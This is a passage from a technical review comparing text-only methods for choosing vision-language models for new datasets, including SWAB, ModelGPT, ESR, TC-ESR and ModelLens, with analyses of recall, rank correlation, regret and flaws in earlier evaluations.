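SWAB has a higher top-5 recall than ModelGPT (0.504 against 0.446) and a higher τ (0.318 against 0.270). Of the 115 places in the true top-five lists, SWAB correctly identifies 58, while ModelGPT and the ImageNet ranking each identify about 51. On the original 35 models, SWAB's recall was 0.498 and its τ was 0.310, but this is hardly an independent test because those models make up most of the larger zoo.

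Removing either half of SWAB lowers its recall by two to three places out of 115. The transferred ranks alone fill 59 places, one more than the full method, so the simpler half is enough for finding good models. Combining the halves mainly improves the order of the models, because τ for the transferred ranks alone is only 0.217.

The transferred ranks also beat the average rank over all reference classes, which fills 51 places. Since the matching cancels out, this gain must come from the filter and the remaining weight. ImageNet contributes 1,000 of the 2,279 classes in the 23 datasets, so an average over all classes is largely an ImageNet ranking. Removing irrelevant classes makes it more specific to the target.

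The first two rows test the modality gap most directly, because they leave out ImageNet accuracy and the transferred ranks. Correcting the captions raised the number of places filled from about 25 to 43, but τ rose only from 0.061 to 0.080. The corrected text scores still do worse than ImageNet accuracy by both measures, so the modality gap explains only part of the failure of text scores.

SWAB also did better with a separate offset for each class. When Yi and colleagues gave every class in a reference dataset the same average offset, SWAB without transferred ranks had a recall of 0.443, no better than ModelGPT. Separate offsets raised it to 0.474. This fits the argument that a constant offset is mostly harmless and that differences between classes cause the errors.

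Yang and colleagues reran SWAB on the benchmark they used for DCD, where its τ was again 0.318, compared with 0.267 for ModelGPT. Its NDCG@5 was 0.616, barely above the 0.609 of the simple method based on hand-made groups of datasets. When they scored the whole predicted top five instead of only the shared models, SWAB's lead over ModelGPT almost disappeared (0.828 against 0.826). SWAB picked the best model on eight datasets, one more than ModelGPT.

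### When there is no close class to borrow from

SWAB should work best when the target contains everyday objects, because most of its reference classes are everyday objects. It should work less well on medical images, because only seven of the 2,279 classes are medical: five grades of eye disease in retina scans and two kinds of tissue in tumour slides. A retina task can use only the two tissue classes or classes that aren't medical.

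The names of the eye-disease grades differ by only a word or two, such as "mild" or "severe", so any reference class is about equally similar to all five. The transport plan must still give each grade a fifth of the weight, so tiny differences in the text features determine which grade gets which offset. The differences between the grades' offsets would be mostly noise, yet they can change which grade a caption is assigned to.

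Satellite images show a different weakness, since their class names have many close matches. "Forest" is a class in the two satellite datasets and in CIFAR-100, which contains ordinary photographs. Classes with identical names have identical transport costs, so the plan does not favor a forest seen from above over one seen from the ground. The two classes could have quite different offsets and model rankings.

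The results for individual datasets mostly agree with this. In the rerun by Kwon and colleagues, SWAB's top-5 recall was 0.04 on retina scans and 0 on tumour slides. On the two satellite datasets it was 0.60 and 1.00, the same as for the ImageNet ranking. SWAB's gains came mainly from flowers, pets, handwritten digits, facial expressions, object counting and printed sentences, where it picked about one more correct model per dataset.

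Across the six datasets where the ImageNet ranking found none of the best models, SWAB found on average 1.3 of the 30 best models, while picking at random would find about 3.5. SWAB therefore does little to close the capability gap where it is widest. Three of the six datasets are distance-estimation tasks, whose class names describe how far away something is, and object names are a poor guide to that.

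Kwon and colleagues also found a case where a related reference dataset helped. On retina scans, SWAB's first choice was 49 points less accurate than the best model. Their own method, which also compares the type of image, took almost all its evidence from the tumour slides and chose a model only 2 points below the best. Without the tumour slides, its choice was 21 points below the best. This is a single target, and the model that did well on tumour slides may have suited retina scans partly by luck. Still, the tumour slides were in SWAB's reference pool, and SWAB didn't make use of them because it matches class names.

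A larger reference pool would also help. Tan and colleagues' concept graph in MLL can be extended with new concepts without retesting the VLMs on the old ones, so a hospital could add medical images to it. But someone would have to collect and label those images first, and if they came from the hospital's own task, it could test the candidates on them directly.

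## Does text-only selection choose good models?

The evidence on ModelGPT and SWAB so far concerns how many of the five best VLMs each method finds. A user who deploys one VLM cares more about the model ranked first. In October 2026, Kwon and colleagues measured how good that model is by calculating the simple regret of each method's first choice. They used the accuracies that Yi and colleagues had released for 43 VLMs on 23 datasets, and corrected two flaws in the earlier test procedure.

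### Two leaks in the earlier tests

ModelGPT and SWAB left out the target dataset when fitting their regressions, but included it when choosing the regressions' inputs. The candidates were ImageNet accuracy, caption scores and granularity scores, alone or combined, and both papers kept the option with the best average over all 23 datasets. The true ranking of models on Pets, for example, therefore influenced how each method ranked models on Pets.

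ImageNet caused the other leak. Both methods can use ImageNet accuracy as an input, and ImageNet was also one of the 23 targets, so for that target the input already includes the result being predicted.

Kwon and colleagues chose the inputs separately for each target, using only the other datasets. They also dropped ImageNet as a target but kept it as a reference dataset, which left 22 targets.

| Leak removed | ModelGPT, top-5 recall | ModelGPT, τ | SWAB, top-5 recall | SWAB, τ |
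|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 0.267 | 0.504 | 0.320 |
| Choice of inputs | 0.435 | 0.252 | 0.496 | 0.302 |
| ImageNet as a target | 0.418 | 0.233 | 0.482 | 0.294 |
| Both | 0.411 | 0.180 | 0.474 | 0.283 |

Removing both leaks lowers ModelGPT's τ by a third and SWAB's by less, so the leaks had inflated both scores. SWAB still ranks ahead of ModelGPT without them.

ModelGPT's original recall of 0.443 and τ of 0.267 are the same as those Yi and colleagues report for ranking models by ImageNet accuracy alone. The results also match when ImageNet is removed as a target, with a recall of 0.418 and a τ of 0.233. The likely reason is that the original procedure kept ImageNet accuracy as its only input. A regression with one input and a positive weight ranks models in the same order as that input.

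When the target's results no longer influenced the choice of inputs, ModelGPT scored below the ImageNet ranking. The text scores therefore seem to have added nothing to the ranking in the original test and made it slightly worse in the corrected one. Yang and colleagues also found little difference in their rerun with 48 VLMs, with an NDCG@5 of 0.544 for ModelGPT and 0.539 for the ImageNet ranking.

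### Regret of the first choice

To make regrets comparable across datasets, Kwon and colleagues also divide each one by the spread of the candidates' accuracies:

$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{a_{\text{best}} - a_{\text{chosen}}}{a_{\text{best}} - \ell}$$

Here ℓ is the lowest accuracy in the zoo after excluding models with accuracy below *Q*₁ − 1.5(*Q*₃ − *Q*₁) as unusually weak. *Q*₁ and *Q*₃ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of accuracy in the zoo.

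Suppose nine models have accuracies of 10, 62, 66, 70, 74, 78, 82, 86 and 90%. The quartiles are 66 and 82, so the cut-off is 66 − 1.5 × 16 = 42 and the model at 10% is excluded. The remaining accuracies span 28 points, from 62 to 90%. Choosing the model at 82% gives a regret of 8 points and a normalised regret of 8/28, or 29%. Dividing by the full range of 80 points would give 10%, because the model at 10% widens the range.

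The adjustment matters on real data. In the simulated maze, the VLM with the highest ImageNet accuracy is 9.1 points below the best model, a gap equal to 99% of the range. On handwritten digits, it is 13.0 points below, but that is 27% of the range.

The table shows averages over the 22 targets. ESR and TC-ESR are the new methods from Kwon and colleagues, explained below. The best fixed model is the single VLM with the highest average accuracy on these targets, which a user could only know in hindsight.

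| Method | Regret (points) | Normalised regret | Top-5 recall | τ | Different models chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 7.23 | 24.7% | 0.418 | 0.233 | 1 |
| Average rank over reference classes | 7.35 | 25.7% | 0.418 | 0.230 | 1 |
| ModelGPT | 7.11 | 24.3% | 0.411 | 0.180 | 3 |
| SWAB | 7.39 | 25.8% | 0.474 | 0.283 | 5 |
| ESR | 5.83 | 22.6% | 0.318 | 0.182 | 2 |
| TC-ESR | 4.66 | 17.8% | 0.400 | 0.227 | 8 |
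| Best fixed model | 5.52 | 21.6% | – | – | 1 |

The first four methods have almost the same average regret, and each usually recommends the same model whatever the task. The ImageNet ranking chose one model for all 22 targets, and the average-rank method chose a different one for all 22. ModelGPT was run ten times on each target and chose the same model, evidently the one ranked first on ImageNet, in 209 of the 220 runs.

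The other 11 choices seem to depend on the random noise that ModelGPT adds to its captions. On traffic signs, for example, ModelGPT's average regret is 6.11 points, which is what you would get if seven runs chose the ImageNet favourite, with a regret of 8.73, and three chose the best model. Those three runs account for nearly all of ModelGPT's 0.12-point lead over the ImageNet ranking.

SWAB departed from its most frequent choice more often, in 19% of runs, but its regret was still slightly higher than the ImageNet ranking's. Its top-5 recall was clearly better.

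ESR, short for expected source regret, picks the model with the lowest average regret on the reference datasets. The best accuracy on each dataset is the same whichever model one picks, so for *n* reference datasets

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_s \big(a_s^{\text{best}} - a_s(m)\big) = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_s a_s(m)$$

and ESR simply picks the model with the highest average accuracy. It uses no captions, regression or modality-gap correction, yet it has a lower regret than ModelGPT and SWAB. For 21 of the 22 targets, it chose the same model as the best fixed choice in hindsight. The difference between 5.83 and 5.52 therefore comes from a single target, where ESR's choice was about seven points worse.

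Average accuracy and average rank can favor different models. Suppose model P scores 80, 80 and 60% on three datasets and model Q scores 81, 81 and 40%. Q has the better average rank because it wins twice, but P has the better average accuracy, at 73% against 67%. Kwon and colleagues take ESR's success as a sign that regret is more informative than rank, but their comparison doesn't isolate this because the two methods also weight datasets differently. The average-rank method averages over classes, 1,000 of which come from ImageNet, while ESR gives every dataset equal weight.

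### Why better top-five lists came with worse choices

Among the six methods, those with higher recall tend to have higher regret. SWAB has the highest recall and the highest regret, while ESR has the lowest recall and the second-lowest regret. The rank correlation between a method's average recall and the quality of its choices is −0.83.

On traffic signs, for example, SWAB found three of the five best models and put them in the right order (recall 0.6, τ 1), but the model it ranked first was 8.7 points below the best. TC-ESR found only one of the five (recall 0.2, τ 0), but it was the best model and TC-ESR ranked it first.

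Recall also doesn't measure the size of a mistake. A model in sixth place, half a point behind the leader, counts as a miss just like the model in last place. On retina scans, the ImageNet ranking and ESR both have a recall of 0, but the ImageNet ranking's top choice is 49.8 points below the best model and ESR's is 20.6 points below. A model that is rarely among the best but also rarely very bad can have both low recall and low regret.

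The correlation of −0.83 still understates how useful recall is. The average regrets of the four older methods lie within 0.28 points of each other, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between that group and the two new methods. On single datasets, when two methods differed in both recall and regret, the one with higher recall had the higher regret in only 26% of comparisons. For τ, the share was 43%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

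ModelGPT and SWAB still did badly when Kwon and colleagues chose the methods' inputs to minimise regret on the reference datasets instead of to maximise recall and τ. ModelGPT's regret barely changed, at 7.14 points, and SWAB's rose to 8.58.

### Weighting the reference datasets by similarity

ESR gives nearly the same answer for every task, so it can't do much better than the best fixed model. TC-ESR (target-conditioned ESR) gives more weight to the reference datasets that resemble the target. Like ModelGPT, it uses only class names and a short description of the target. Its similarity score *S* for reference dataset *s* is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

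- *D* is 1 if the two datasets contain the same type of image and 0 otherwise. A language model sorts the descriptions into seven types, such as medical images, satellite images, and documents or digits.
- *L* measures how well the class names match. For each class name, TC-ESR finds the most similar name in the other dataset. It then averages these similarities in both directions.
- *G* measures whether the class names are equally fine-grained, by comparing the median distance between the names within each dataset.

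*G* makes sense only if the classes are kinds of thing, such as breeds or vehicles, and not if they are counts or degrees of severity. It applies to 13 of the 22 targets. For the others, *S* is the average of *D* and *L*. TC-ESR then picks the model *m* with the lowest weighted regret:

$$\sum_s w_s\,\big(a_s^{\text{best}} - a_s(m)\big), \qquad w_s = \frac{e^{S_s/\lambda}}{\sum_u e^{S_u/\lambda}}$$

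The number λ sets how strongly the weights favour similar datasets. TC-ESR chooses λ separately for each target by testing eight values on the reference datasets.

When λ is small, image type largely determines the weights. A match on *D* adds 1/3 to *S* when all three numbers apply. At λ = 0.05, one of the eight values, this multiplies the dataset's weight by about 800. Whenever at least one reference dataset had the same image type as the target, the datasets of that type together received more than 99.3% of the total weight.

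For ordinary photographs of objects, TC-ESR mostly reproduces the ImageNet ranking. Its regret equals that of the ImageNet favourite on ten targets, and it chose its most common model on ten targets too, so that model is almost certainly the ImageNet favourite. On the other 12, TC-ESR did better than the ImageNet favourite on seven and worse on five.

TC-ESR's mistakes show the limits of sorting tasks by image type. For house numbers, it relied mainly on handwritten digits and chose a model 17.5 points below the best one, which ESR had picked. For judging the distance to the nearest car, it treated the photographs as ordinary object photographs and gave almost no weight to the two other distance-estimation tasks, because they contain synthetic images. It chose the ImageNet favourite, 12.5 points below the best model.

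### One dataset supplies most of the gain

Most of TC-ESR's advantage comes from the retina scans, where it relied on the tumour slides and scored only 2.2 points below the best model. Kwon and colleagues recalculated the averages without the retina scans.

| Method | Regret, all 22 targets | Regret without retina scans |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 7.23 | 5.20 |
| Average rank over reference classes | 7.35 | 5.65 |
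| ModelGPT | 7.11 | 5.08 |
| SWAB | 7.39 | 5.40 |
| ESR | 5.83 | 5.13 |
| TC-ESR | 4.66 | 4.78 |
| Best fixed model | 5.52 | 4.81 |

Without the retina scans, ESR no longer beats ModelGPT, and TC-ESR's lead over ModelGPT shrinks from 2.45 points to 0.30. TC-ESR's lead in normalised regret is more robust, at 18.5% against ModelGPT's 22.1%. About half of that lead comes from the simulated maze, where the candidates' accuracies span only nine points, excluding outliers, so a gain of three points has a large effect on normalised regret.

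Kwon and colleagues give no error bars or significance tests for regret. A rough calculation from their results for single datasets gives TC-ESR's lead over ModelGPT a standard error of about 2.2 points across all 22 targets, nearly as large as the lead itself. Without the retina scans, the lead is 0.30 points, with a standard error of about 0.6. TC-ESR may therefore have no advantage on a typical task, though a large gain on a few unusual ones would be valuable.

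The retina result may also partly reflect how the test measures accuracy. Judging by the regret and normalised regret, the best VLM on this dataset must be at least 71% accurate. Roughly three quarters of its eyes are healthy, so a VLM could reach 71% by calling nearly every eye healthy. If the best models do this, the tumour slides may have led TC-ESR to pick a model biased towards answering "healthy" instead of one that recognises eye disease.

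TC-ESR is also sensitive to some design choices. Calculating *G* from the mean distance between class names instead of the median raises the regret from 4.66 to 7.74 points, which is worse than the ImageNet ranking. Leaving out *G* raises it to 8.22. Changing the language model or the text encoder has little effect, with regrets between 4.83 and 4.88. Kwon and colleagues state that they fixed the design before testing it on the targets, which gives some protection against a lucky choice. But an average over 22 datasets can move by a point or more when the model chosen for one dataset changes from good to very bad.

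Every comparison uses the same 43 models, all from 2023 or earlier, and Kwon and colleagues did not repeat it with other subsets of the zoo. This matters more for regret than for correlations. The ImageNet ranking's regret of 7.23 reflects the choice of one VLM, which does very badly on retina scans. Removing that VLM would put a different one first, and the regret of the ImageNet ranking, ModelGPT and SWAB could change considerably.

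### Learning from public records

ESR and TC-ESR need the accuracy of every VLM on every reference dataset, so adding a VLM means testing it on all the datasets, and adding a dataset means testing all the VLMs on it. MLL also tests each VLM in advance, on up to about 680,000 images. Tan and colleagues propose running these tests once, when someone uploads the model.

ModelLens, from Cai and colleagues, instead learns from published results. Its 1.62 million records cover 47,000 models and 9,600 datasets, and come from Hugging Face, PapersWithCode and a leaderboard for language models. Each record gives one model's score on one dataset by one measure. The records include results for less than 0.4% of the possible model-dataset pairs.

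ModelLens gives each model a score with two parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{prior}(\text{size, design family}) + \text{residual}(\text{model, dataset, task, measure})$$

The prior captures general trends, such as larger models doing better. The residual estimates how well a particular model suits a particular dataset. For models and datasets in its training records, ModelLens can use what it learned about each one individually. Training randomly hides their identities so that ModelLens also learns to rely on names and written descriptions. A user can then get a ranking of models for a new dataset from the dataset's description alone.

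Cai and colleagues tested this on datasets and models released after those in the training records.

| Test | Weighted τ | Best model ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Missing results for known models and datasets | 0.868 | 15.3% |
| New datasets | 0.745 | 26.6% |
| New models | 0.402 | 0.9% |

ModelLens ranks known models fairly well on new datasets, but it almost never identifies the best model among new ones, so it helps least when a user wants the latest model. These figures also don't measure how much accuracy the user loses by following the ranking, so they aren't comparable to the regrets above.

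On eight common image datasets, ModelLens had an average weighted τ of 0.369 without running any candidate, while LogME had 0.229. LogME did better on aircraft, cars, textures and pets, averaging 0.57 against 0.43, but on flowers, food, countries and satellite images it averaged −0.11 and ModelLens 0.30. Asking GPT-5 for a ranking gave 0.201 over all eight. Adding features from the candidates raised ModelLens to 0.609, but this requires running every candidate on the target images.

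Public records also mix results from zero-shot use, fine-tuning and different prompts. A VLM's high score on Pets after fine-tuning is weak evidence of how well it will classify pets without further training. ModelLens compares models only within the same dataset, task and measure, so it doesn't compare accuracies with other kinds of score. But two accuracies on the same dataset can still come from different procedures. The table that Kwon and colleagues used has only 989 entries, but they all come from the same zero-shot test.
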